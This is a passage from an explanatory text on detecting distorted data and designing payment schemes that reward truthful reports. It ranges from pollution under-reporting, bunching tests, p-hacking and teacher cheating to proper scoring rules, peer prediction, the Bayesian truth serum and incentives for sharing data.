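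*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) applies the method to cities. It subtracts a city's rank in reported GDP from its rank in light, so a city that is 30th in light but 20th in GDP scores 10 and is more likely to be over-reporting. Scores were lower where social media carried articles with specific GDP figures, but articles on GDP without figures had no such association.

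A developer can do something similar with a corpus by sampling claims about things that have been measured, such as the battery life of a phone, and comparing the text with the measurements. Sometimes web text is the independent measure. Alberto Cavallo (2013) collected prices from online supermarkets in Argentina and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. The shops had no interest in the inflation statistics, and a shop that posts a false price has to sell at that price or annoy its customers. For label sets, the experts' repeat judgements provide the independent measure. Neither method helps with questions that have no measurement to compare against, such as which of two poems is better.

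### Watching what happens when manipulation becomes harder

Chinese cities once reported their own air quality to a central government that judged local officials partly by the results. The government then automated the monitors, on different dates in different cities, so that readings went directly to the capital. Changing the monitoring would not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in a city's reported pollution on that date would suggest that local officials had been lowering the readings.

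Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, measured these jumps for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. They used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the readings before the change and another to those after it, then measures the gap between the two on the day of the change. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the new readings are right, the old ones were about 26 per cent too low, because 1/1.35 is 0.74. People searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the change, so the false readings had probably led some to go without protection.

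A dust storm could cause a jump in one city's readings, but dust storms would not coincide with hundreds of different automation dates. A more serious worry is that automation changed the instruments as well as who controlled them. New monitors might read higher than old ones or stand in dirtier streets, and either difference would look like dishonesty in this comparison. In their working paper, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those whose air had actually been dirtier. Officials in dirty cities had more to hide, so this pattern supports manipulation as the explanation, although poor cities may also have had worse equipment.

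The design can also underestimate the bias. If officials know the date in advance, they may raise their figures gradually so that the change attracts less attention. The jump also measures only the distortion that automation removes. If a city sprays water around its monitors to settle the dust, the readings will be too low both before and after automation.

Websites sometimes provide a similar comparison for text. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only people who had booked a room could post, and on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Independent hotels with a single owner had the most to gain from fake reviews, because a chain that is caught risks its reputation everywhere. These hotels had more favourable reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and the hotels next door to them had more unfavourable ones. Possible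 differences between the travellers who use each site would not easily explain why a hotel's ratings depend on who owns its neighbour.

A developer who pays raters can make such a change herself. She can give a random half of them twice as long for each comparison, or pay them by the hour, and see whether their choices differ from those of the other half. If the hurried raters choose the longer answer more often, she knows the direction of the effect and has an estimate of its size. She would still miss any bias that both groups share.

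### Looking for bunching at a threshold

Before China automated its air monitoring, a city earned credit for each "Blue Sky Day", when its air pollution index was 100 or lower. An official gained a lot by turning a 102 into a 99 but nothing by turning a 150 into a 140. If officials responded to this reward, the data should show too many days at or just below the cut-off and too few just above it.

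Suppose a city reports 130 days with an index from 96 to 100 and 70 days from 101 to 105. Over such a narrow range, unaltered readings should split about evenly, with about 100 days on each side and a standard deviation of 7. A surplus of 30 is more than four standard deviations, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The simplest explanation is that the city changed the readings for about 30 days from above 100 to 100 or below.

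This calculation ignores the possibility that 98 is naturally a little more common than 103. Justin McCrary's density test (2008) allows for that. It sorts the records into narrow bins, none of which straddles the cut-off, fits a smooth line to the bins on each side, and compares the heights at which the two lines reach the cut-off:

θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

If the lines meet, θ is zero. If we ignore any slope, θ in the example is ln(70/130), or −0.62, with a standard error of about 0.15.

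*Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a set of slides on a newer study of Chinese pollution control, cites Ghanem and Zhang (2014) as having documented this bunching. They judged that about half the cities in their data had reported dubious PM10 levels.

The density test assumes that the number of honest records does not jump at the threshold, but sometimes it does. McCrary found no jump at 50 per cent in the vote shares of candidates for the US House of Representatives, but a large one in votes on bills inside the House, where narrow victories are much more common than narrow defeats. The counts were accurate, and the jump arises because party leaders know roughly how members will vote and can bargain for the last few votes or avoid a vote they would lose. The test can also miss manipulation, for instance if officials move equal numbers of records up and down across the threshold.

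Many journals prefer results with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. In *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back*, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) collected 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. The surplus equalled 10 to 20 per cent of the results that had only just passed. They concluded that some researchers whose first analysis missed the threshold had tried others until one passed.

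Journals also reject weak results, and that alone would leave few high p-values in print. Brodeur and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by assuming that a journal's preference grows steadily with the strength of a result, so it cannot create a hump just past the significance threshold. If editors treat 0.05 as a sharp boundary, that assumption is wrong and they cause part of the surplus. The researchers also had to adjust for rounding, which can push results over the threshold. An estimate printed as 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02 has a ratio of exactly 2, just above the 1.96 needed for significance, even if the unrounded figures would have fallen short.

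A later study, *Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020), covered more than 21,000 tests from 25 journals. The problem was worst for instrumental variables, a method that leaves the researcher many choices, and much smaller for randomised experiments. It had not diminished over time.

Bunching shows that somebody moved records, but it rarely shows which ones. In the example, 100 of the 130 days just below the line were presumably recorded accurately. A developer could give less weight to all 130, but she could not pick out the 30 that were moved.

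Most text has no threshold, but websites create a few. Yelp rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so a rise from 3.24 to 3.26 changes the displayed rating from 3 to 3.5. Anderson and Magruder (2012) found that an extra half star made restaurants in San Francisco sell out considerably more often, but they found no sign that restaurants had pushed their ratings across the boundaries. In labelled data, the log of working times can show whether raters are responding to a threshold. If a platform rejects any rating made in less than 60 seconds and many raters finish in 61, some of them probably waited for the minimum time to pass.

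### Searching for patterns that honest work rarely produces

In *Rotten Apples*, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) looked for teachers who had altered their pupils' answer sheets. They had each pupil's answers to every question of a multiple-choice test given in Chicago's public schools between 1993 and 2000. A teacher who wants to raise scores quickly may fill in the same run of correct answers on several sheets. Suppose each pupil has a 1 in 64 chance of giving a certain run of six answers, and 10 pupils in a class of 20 give it. If the pupils worked independently, this would happen about once in 7 trillion classes.

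But pupils in the same class do not answer independently, because they have had the same lessons. If their teacher spent a week on fractions, many of them may get the same six fraction questions right. Jacob and Levitt therefore combined several signs. They looked for unlikely blocks of identical answers, for answers that were unusually alike across the class, and for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. They also looked for classes whose scores rose sharply one year and failed to keep up the next, as one would expect if the pupils had never learned the material.

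Either sign may have an innocent cause, but the innocent causes should rarely coincide. Suppose that 50 classes in 1,000 have strange answers and 50 have strange changes in scores. If the two were unrelated, only two or three classes would have both. If 30 classes do, most need another explanation. By this reasoning, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. Cheating became more common when the rewards for high scores increased, even slightly.

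The estimate assumes that honest teaching does not produce large gains and suspicious answers together. Chicago's school authorities let the researchers check this in 2002, when outside staff retested more than a hundred classes, including some the method had flagged. Scores in the suspected classes fell sharply, by more than a year's worth of learning in reading. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers mostly kept them. The method therefore distinguished good teachers from cheats, which a test based on large gains alone could not have done.

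Digit tests are cheaper and much less reliable. Benford's law is a formula for how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers:

P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of the numbers in many datasets should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Steady growth produces this pattern. A town growing by 7 per cent a year takes about ten years to go from 10,000 people to 20,000, but only about a year and a half to go from 90,000 to 100,000, so a census is far more likely to record a population beginning with 1 than with 9. People who invent figures tend to use the digits too evenly, and auditors check accounts for this. Michalski and Stoltz (2013), cited by Martinez, found that countries' balance of payments data depart from the law.

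Many honest datasets also depart from Benford's law. The law works best for numbers that range from tens to millions without natural limits. Nearly all adults are between 100 and 199 centimetres tall, so nearly all their heights begin with 1. Voting districts are often drawn to be similar in size, which constrains the first digits of the vote counts. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) concluded that tests based on the law did little better than tossing a coin when applied to elections.

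Large samples make false alarms more likely. Suppose that 31.1 per cent of the numbers in an honest dataset begin with 1, instead of the 30.1 per cent that Benford's law predicts. With 1,000 numbers, the difference is well within the range of chance. With 100,000, it is about seven standard errors, and the honest data will decisively fail a routine test.

A digit test based on Benford's law can catch someone who makes numbers up, but not someone who multiplies every real figure by the same amount, which is the simplest kind of exaggeration. If a company adds 10 per cent to every figure in its accounts, some numbers that began with 1 will now begin with 2, but others that began with 9 will now begin with 1, and the proportions of first digits stay the same.

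With text, the closest equivalent of Jacob and Levitt's method is to look for accounts that repeat each other's wording, post at the same times or share unusual mistakes. With labels, a developer can look for raters who agree on wrong answers more often than the difficulty of the questions would explain. But innocent copying is common on the web. Newspapers reprint agency reports and students learn from the same textbook, so here too it helps to require more than one sign.

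### Why a flagged record may well be honest

The chance that a flagged record is distorted depends on how common distortion is, as well as on how accurate the test is. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of distorted records and 5 per cent of undistorted ones. If 50 records in 1,000 are distorted, the test flags 40 of them, along with about 48 of the 950 undistorted records. Only about 46 per cent of the flagged records are then distorted, though many people would take a flag from such a test as near proof.

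| Share of records that are distorted | Distorted records flagged, per 1,000 | Honest records flagged, per 1,000 | Chance that a flagged record is distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, in every row. This is strong evidence, but in the top rows the prior odds of distortion are low. A second test with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. At a base rate of 5 per cent, about 93 per cent of the records that fail both tests are distorted. However, requiring a record to fail both misses 18 of the 50 distorted records.

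How the developer should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It would be unjust to dismiss a teacher on a 46 per cent chance of guilt. But if the developer deletes every flagged page, she loses about 48 honest pages in 1,000 and cuts the share of distorted ones from 5 per cent to about 1. That may be worthwhile if she has plenty of text and the honest pages she loses are a random selection.

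Programs that detect AI-written text may themselves bias a corpus. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven of these programs on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the programs labelled 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors may do better, but a developer who had cleaned a corpus with these seven would have made it less representative by removing much of the writing that non-native speakers had done themselves.

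Anyone using a detector also needs to know its error rates, which are hard to measure. To learn that it flags 80 per cent of distorted records, somebody must already know which records are distorted. Chicago could check for cheating by retesting its pupils, but for most web text, developers can only test a detector on fakes they wrote themselves or on the cruder fakes already caught. It will probably do worse on the rest.

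### Tracing text to its origin

When a corpus has no thresholds and few of its claims can be measured, a developer can still find out who produced the text through a provenance audit, which records where each part of a dataset came from. The audit can show that a writer had a stake, which is the first thing a reader needs to know for a source model, but it cannot show that the page is distorted.

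Audits of this kind have become much larger. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, traced nearly 4,000 public datasets to their sources by hand. They focused mostly on licences and on which languages and countries the data represent, so their records are more useful for finding out who may use a dataset than who gains from its contents.

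The audit of state media by Li and colleagues gets closer to interests, and its method shows where such audits can go wrong. The researchers took a list of 640 state media outlets, had a language model suggest the web addresses of each outlet's newspapers and channels, and checked every suggestion by hand. They then extracted all the pages in the corpora that came from the resulting 1,183 addresses. The results therefore depend heavily on the list. Reclassifying Voice of America's parent agency alone moved 58 per cent of the English pages from American state media from the independent group to the controlled one. The results also depend on how copies are counted. The 118 million articles fall to 58 million if each text counts only once, since the same page often appears in several crawls. The larger number better reflects what a model would see if it were trained on all the crawls.

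A user usually wants to know where a particular answer came from, which an audit of the whole corpus doesn't show. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, helps with this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are all public. It finds long word sequences in an answer that also appear verbatim in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. The search covers trillions of words and takes a few seconds. If a sentence about a medicine matches a leaflet from its manufacturer, the user can give it less weight.

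A match does not prove that the document caused the answer. The model might have written the same sentence without it, and an answer can also draw on documents whose wording it does not repeat. Other methods are designed to estimate causes directly. Ideally, researchers would retrain the model without a document and see whether the answer changes, but doing this for billions of documents would be far too expensive. They therefore approximate the result from how each document would adjust the model's internal numbers during training.

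*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) applied such a method to a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). The method was better than an ordinary text search at finding documents that influenced the model's answers, but worse at finding documents that stated the fact in question. For example, the documents that make a model more likely to name a capital city need not name it. The two kinds of document overlapped more as models became larger and trained on more text.

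Estimating the influence of one document at a time can also hide a campaign. Removing any one of the 300 copies of the kettle manufacturer's paragraph will hardly change the model, so each will seem harmless. A developer would have to group the copies first and then estimate the effect of removing them all together. She can do this for her own corpus, but outsiders can do it only for the few models whose training data are public.

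To trace how labels and ratings were produced, users need a record of who gave each answer, how long it took and what the job paid. Many published datasets keep only the final label, so users cannot look for clusters of raters or suspicious working times, or tell which labels came from the people with the strongest reason to hurry.

### Producers who know the test

All these methods work best on producers who do not expect them. An official who learns that analysts look for bunching at 100 can lower every reading by a tenth, which removes the bunching but makes the data less accurate. Someone who invents accounts can have a computer draw the digits from Benford's law. A teacher who has read Jacob and Levitt can change answers to different questions on each sheet. Ghanem and Zhang found signs that officials in Chinese cities were already being careful, since suspicious readings tended to occur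 on days when they would be hardest to notice.

Automation did not end the manipulation either. The study discussed in *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* reports that a reform of pollution monitoring led to under-reporting and to new collusive ties formed through procurement, not just to the use of existing connections. A jump in readings after a reform is therefore good evidence that earlier readings were too low, but it does not guarantee that the new ones will stay accurate.

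Keeping a test secret gives only temporary protection, for the reasons that Hardt and colleagues gave about secret scoring rules. A test lasts longer if it is hard to pass dishonestly. To fake its exports convincingly, a government would need its trading partners to falsify their own records. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can validate and instead exaggerate public investment and government consumption. Scrutiny of one part of the data can thus push the distortion into another. A government that cared enough about satellite measurements could even distort night-time light by leaving its street lamps on.

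Random checks are harder to prepare for. If experts repeat 2 per cent of a platform's ratings and raters cannot tell which ones, the only sure way to pass is to do every rating properly. But this again requires an independent measure, at least for the sample.

Distortion that all producers share is harder still to find. Suppose that producers i and j report the same fact t, and that both add the same bias b to it. The difference between their reports is

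(t + b + eᵢ) − (t + b + eⱼ) = eᵢ − eⱼ

A bias that all producers share cancels out when they are compared with each other, leaving only their noise. If every Chinese city had lowered its readings by 26 per cent, a comparison between cities would have shown nothing unusual. Automation could still have revealed the distortion, because each city's readings could be compared before and after the change.

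If a developer tests a collection of product reviews for bunching, copied wording and disagreement between reviewers, and finds nothing, she can worry less about a few clumsy fakes. But the tests don't show whether all the reviewers received the product free, because the results would be the same either way.

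## Paying for truth when no one can check the answer

Someone who buys product reviews would have less need to test them for bias if reviewers lost money by misreporting. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment schemes meant to have this effect. These schemes work best for forecasts, because a forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome.

### Forecasts that events will settle

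Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Her client offers to pay her a dollar multiplied by the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she reports a probability p of rain, her expected payment in dollars is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest when p is 1, so she will claim to be certain of rain.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. The rule is proper if forecasters always expect the most from reporting the probability they believe. The logarithmic rule pays C + ln(p), where C is a constant and p is now the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes the chance of rain is q and reports p, she expects

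C + q·ln(p) + (1 − q)·ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal and negative when p is above q, so the honest report earns the most. Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, gives the proof for any number of outcomes. He also describes the quadratic rule, which doubles the probability given to the actual outcome and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. The table shows what the forecaster expects under each rule, with C set at 2.

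| Reported chance of rain | Client's first offer | Logarithmic rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| 70% (her belief) | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the most profitable choice only if the forecaster has no other stake in her report. Suppose she also sells umbrellas and gains v dollars times the probability of rain she announces. If she believes the probability is q and her client pays k dollars per point under the quadratic rule, her most profitable report is q + v/(4k). With v = 4 and k = 10, she announces 80 per cent when she believes 70. Raising k reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. A client who knows v can subtract the rest.

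Under a proper scoring rule, even a founder who sincerely overestimates her sales would have a reason to check her figures, because the error would cost her money.

Prediction markets apply the same idea to a crowd by rewarding each trader for improving on the market's current forecast. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a variant that works even if the outcome is never known. The market stops at random after one of the forecasts and pays the earlier forecasters according to how well they predicted the last one. Each forecaster then does best by being honest if she expects later forecasters to be honest too.

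### Paying people to match each other

For most labels and reviews, nobody learns the right answer. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that use other people's reports instead. In the simplest version, two people who give the same answer both earn a reward, as in the ESP Game for labelling images.

Faltings shows why paying people for matching each other's answers can punish honesty. A passenger flies with an excellent airline, arrives eight hours late and loses her luggage. She knows most other passengers were satisfied, so she expects a better chance of matching one of them if she praises the airline.

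Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem in 2005 by treating each report as a forecast of another person's report. Suppose passengers who had a good flight expect 90 per cent of others to report one, while those who had a bad flight expect 70 per cent to. If the passenger says "bad", the airline's survey company enters a forecast of 70 per cent for her, and if she says "good", it enters 90 per cent. It then scores that forecast against a randomly chosen passenger's report. If she had a bad flight, she believes the figure is 70 per cent, so she faces the same choice as the weather forecaster in the table. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of 1.39 if she says "bad" and 1.24 if she says "good".

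To set this up, the company has to know what each kind of passenger believes, and all passengers of that kind must believe the same thing. Faltings writes that this is why nobody has ever used the method in practice. Rules that pay people for matching answers also give them an easier way to earn the reward. For example, if everyone who labels images calls every picture a horse, their answers will always match without anyone looking at the pictures.

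### Agreement beyond what chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to make the horse strategy worthless. Their rule gives each rater a score on each question:

score = agreement on a shared question − agreement on two different questions

Each comparison counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The second term compares one of the rater's other answers with her peer's answer to a different question. Two raters who label every picture "horse" match as often on different pictures as on the same one.

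Suppose two honest raters both see "yes" on 40 per cent of questions, both see "no" on 40 per cent and differ on the remaining 20. They agree on 80 per cent of shared questions. Each says "yes" half the time, so one rater's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question half the time.

| What the raters do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Average score |
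|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One always says "yes", the other is honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One tosses a coin, the other is honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One reverses her answers, the other is honest | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. They assume that each rater who tries is right more than half the time, and raters don't know who their peers are, so they can't collude.

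Their raters have no stake in the answers and want only to save effort. Now suppose a shop rewards a rater for saying "yes". Let v be the extra amount per question that she gains by always saying "yes" instead of answering honestly, and let k be what the platform pays for each point of score. Honesty earns her 0.3k from the platform and always saying "yes" earns nothing, so she stays honest only if

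0.3k > v

If the shop pays 10 cents for each "yes", an honest rater collects that on half the questions. Always saying "yes" would earn her 5 cents more per question on average, so k must be above about 17 cents.

This calculation assumes that her peers are honest. If only a fraction h are honest and the shop has persuaded the rest always to say "yes", her honest score averages 0.3h, and the platform needs 0.3hk > v. With half the peers honest, k has to be twice as high. With none honest, her score is zero whatever she does, so she might as well take the shop's money, however high k is. The platform therefore has to get her peers answering honestly before the shop persuades them all to say "yes".

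The average honest score also falls when one answer is rare. If raters are right with probability a and the true answer is "yes" for a share s of the questions, that score is 2(2a − 1)²·s(1 − s). The example has a = 0.89 and s = 0.5, which gives about 0.3. If equally accurate raters look for objectionable images and only 1 image in 100 is objectionable, the score falls to 0.012. The platform would then have to pay about 25 times as much per point to outweigh the same outside gain.

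### How well the guarantee holds up in practice

Most of these guarantees concern a rater's average payment. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that they can fail when a platform doesn't pay in proportion to the score, and many platforms don't. Suppose a platform dismisses anyone who scores below zero on a trial question. In the paper's example, two honest raters score below zero 10 per cent of the time, when they disagree on the shared question and their answers to different questions happen to match. Two raters who always say "yes" score exactly zero every time, so careful workers might prefer to do that. The researchers propose a rule for yes-or-no questions under which honesty gives the better chance of reaching any given score.

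*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) offers a similar guarantee for rankings, which are closer to the preference data that developers collect. The rule compares two people's rankings one pair of items at a time and rewards them when they rank the same item higher. The proof assumes that people's rankings tend to resemble each other in a particular way, as they do in several standard models of ranking. Yu tested the rule on simulated rankings and on a dataset of people's sushi preferences.

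How many questions two raters must have in common depends on what the payment rule assumes about their answers. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) looked for rules that work however the raters' honest answers are related. Such a rule must never reward a rater for distorting her answers, and must pay nothing on average when the two raters' answers are unrelated. For yes-or-no questions, they prove that no useful rule meets these conditions with three or fewer shared questions. With four or five there is exactly one, apart from changes of scale, and with six there are others. Dasgupta and Ghosh need only one shared question because they assume that honest raters tend to agree.

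### Asking people to predict everyone else's answers

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec proposed a method that needs only one question and no prior knowledge of people's beliefs. Each respondent gives her own answer and also estimates how many others will give each answer. The method scores her estimate with a logarithmic rule, using the other respondents' answers as the outcome. Her own answer earns

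ln(actual share who gave that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose researchers know that some dubious practice is either common, with 60 per cent of them having done it, or rare, with 20 per cent, and consider both equally likely. Someone who has done it should think it three times as likely to be common as rare, and will predict that 50 per cent of others have done it. Someone who hasn't will think it twice as likely to be rare, and will predict 33 per cent. If there are many respondents and the others are honest, the scores are as follows.

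| Answer | Score if the practice is common | Score if it is rare | Expected by someone who has done it | Expected by someone who hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I have" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "No, I haven't" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Each of them expects a higher score from the truth, although neither knows how common the practice is.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They sent a survey to nearly 6,000 academic psychologists in the United States, and 2,155 responded. The researchers promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice, and told one group that the donation would be larger if their answers were more truthful, as judged by Prelec's scores. These are the shares who admitted to having ever engaged in some of the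 practices.

| Practice | Ordinary survey | With the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reported only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presented an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopped collecting data early because they had the result they wanted | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The higher figures are probably closer to the truth, since people have little reason to confess to something they haven't done. But the increases are mostly modest, and the one for falsification rests on a few dozen admissions at most. The experiment also can't show that the scoring formula caused the increases. Few respondents would have worked out the mathematics, and just hearing that somebody would assess their honesty may have made them more candid. Anonymity must have helped too, because a slightly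 larger donation to charity could hardly outweigh the risk to a career.

Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz criticised the survey in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (2016). They argued that some of the questions were ambiguous, since a researcher can have good reasons for leaving out a measure, and that the share of people who have ever done something is not the share of studies in which they do it. When Fiedler and Schwarz asked German psychologists how often they used such practices, the estimates were much lower. If their criticism is right, paying for truth can produce honest answers that still mislead readers about how common a practice is.

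The theory also has a gap. Faltings notes that its proof of truthfulness requires an unlimited number of respondents, and that Witkowski and Parkes found a small group in which honesty was not the best reply. Witkowski and Parkes, among others, have designed versions that work with as few as three people. But Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that in one of these versions, respondents can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer.

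### Taking away the gain from exaggeration

A developer can sometimes do without payments by combining reports in a way that makes exaggeration useless. Suppose five raters think an item deserves 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9 out of 10. The mean is 5.8, and the fifth rater can pull it closer to her own view by reporting 10, which raises it to 6.0. The median, the middle report once they are in order, stays at 5 no matter how high her report is.

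In general, a rater whose score is above the median can move the median only by reporting a score below it, which takes the result further from her own view. Kleine Buening and colleagues used medians for this reason in their method for strategic raters of language models. But when everybody is honest and errors follow a bell curve, a median needs about 57 per cent more reports than a mean to be equally precise.

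*Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) extends this reasoning to regression, which predicts a number by fitting a formula to data. One of its examples is the fashion chain Zara, which predicts each week's demand partly from its store managers' requests. The managers' pay depends largely on sales in their own stores. Researchers quoted in the paper say the managers often asked for more than they needed, particularly when they suspected the warehouse was short of a popular item.

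Regression usually minimises the squared errors, which makes it behave like a mean. Suppose one manager needs 2 units, another needs 0, and the software fits a single number to both. The result is 1. If the first manager says he needs 4, the result is 2, which is what he wanted. Minimising the absolute errors instead makes regression behave like a median. Dekel and colleagues prove that no group of participants can then lie in a way that benefits some members without harming other members. The proof assumes that each participant cares about the prediction at only one point, and wants it to be as close as possible to the true value there.

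Many interested producers don't want an accurate result. A hotel owner, for example, wants a high rating, and a Zara manager may always want more of a bestseller. In the example with five raters, the one whose honest rating is 4 could report 10 and raise the median from 5 to 6. The median still limits how much one such person can change the result, but it can't protect against a majority of them.

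When participants care about many predictions at once, Dekel and colleagues use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the harm she does to everyone else. In the first example, suppose each rater's loss is the squared distance between the mean and her own view. If the fifth rater reports 10 instead of 9, her loss falls by 1.24, from 10.24 to 9. But the other four raters' losses rise by a total of 1.44, and her charge rises by the same amount, so she does better to report 9. A group can still manipulate the result by giving reports that lower each other's charges.

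### Buying and pooling datasets

The same problem arises when hospitals or companies pool data to train a model, because rewards for quantity encourage padding. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* bases each participant's reward on a comparison with everyone else's data. In the simplest case, where every item is a number, the method draws one number at random from the other participants' data and finds what share of their remaining data lies at or below it. It also calculates the best estimate of that share from the participant's own submission. The smaller the squared difference between the estimate and the actual share, the higher the reward.

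If the others are honest, a participant can expect the lowest loss by submitting all her real data unchanged, because made-up numbers can only make the estimate worse on average. This result is exact if the organiser knows in advance how likely each possible pattern of data is. A simpler version needs no such knowledge, but a participant may gain a little by lying. The most she can gain is

¼ · (1/a + 1/b)

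where b is the number of items in the comparison set and a is the number in her own submission, including any of the others' data that the organiser adds to it. With 25,000 items on each side, this comes to 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a simulation with yes-or-no data, each of three standard tests for comparing datasets rewarded at least one kind of fabrication, while the new method penalised them all. The researchers then tried the simpler version on sets of questions padded by a language model. Doubling a dataset this way raised the participant's loss from 0.0003 to 0.0011 with 500 genuine questions, and from 0.00003 to 0.0005 with 2,500. The simpler version also caught fake pictures of flowers. The standard tests detected the fake text and pictures too, so the new method's advantage on such data is its proof. Better fakes might be harder for all the methods to detect.

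The proof assumes that everyone's data come from the same source. A children's hospital that joined a group of general hospitals would look dishonest because its patients are different. A developer who used the method on web text would penalise unusual writers along with dishonest ones.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* uses an independent check where one is available. The organiser keeps a set of test data that no participant has seen, and values a dataset D by

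ln(probability of the test data given D) − ln(probability of the test data without D)

This again applies the logarithmic scoring rule, treating a whole dataset as a forecast. To divide the rewards fairly, the organiser uses the Shapley value, which is the average amount a participant's data adds across every order in which the participants could have joined. Participants therefore earn more for supplying data nobody else has than for repeating what others supply.

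Honesty is an equilibrium if everyone accepts the same statistical model, the test data really follow that model, and each participant believes the others are honest. The researchers also assume nobody can enter under several names. They tested the method on simulated data, heart disease records, power plant readings and images of blood cells, mostly with three participants. One participant tried withholding half its data, submitting all of its data three times, mislabelling some of it, adding noise to the inputs or adding mislabelled synthetic examples. Honest data earned the most in the main tests. But when the researchers added a lot of noise to the test data, withholding data or submitting noisy data sometimes earned more than honesty, because these strategies led to less confident predictions. A cap on rewards could also let a participant who submitted three copies earn as much as an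 honest one.

If there are no separate test data, the organiser can set aside part of each participant's contribution and use it to test the other participants' data. The organiser must not count a participant's results on its own part, since the participant could choose that part to match the rest of its data. Even then, the check again depends on the other participants.

Some groups train a model without pooling their data, by exchanging the adjustments each member's data would make to it. In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, Chen and Wang (2026) show how a member can manipulate this exchange when the group is estimating an average. If one of five members doubles all its adjustments, its weight in the result rises from a fifth to a third. Chen and Wang propose payments between members that limit the total gain from such manipulation,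 however long training lasts.

### Raters who agree for the wrong reason

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives nothing to raters who always say "yes", but it rewards any other pattern that raters share. Suppose half the products in a survey come from one company, and two raters who own its shares call all its products good and all the others bad. They agree on every shared question, and their answers to different questions match half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 for honest raters. The platform would pay them extra for their bias, even if they had never met or made a plan.

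Two raters who copy the same chatbot earn 0.5 in the same way, if it says "yes" half the time and always gives them both the same answer. Zhang and colleagues, who study labels that workers copy from chatbots, propose that the platform ask a chatbot too, and compare raters only on questions to which its chatbot gave the same answer. Among the questions where the chatbot said "yes", two raters who copied it always agree, whether the questions are the same or different, so they score zero. Honest raters still earn something for what they know beyond the chatbot's answer. In the example, honest raters average 0.19 if the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

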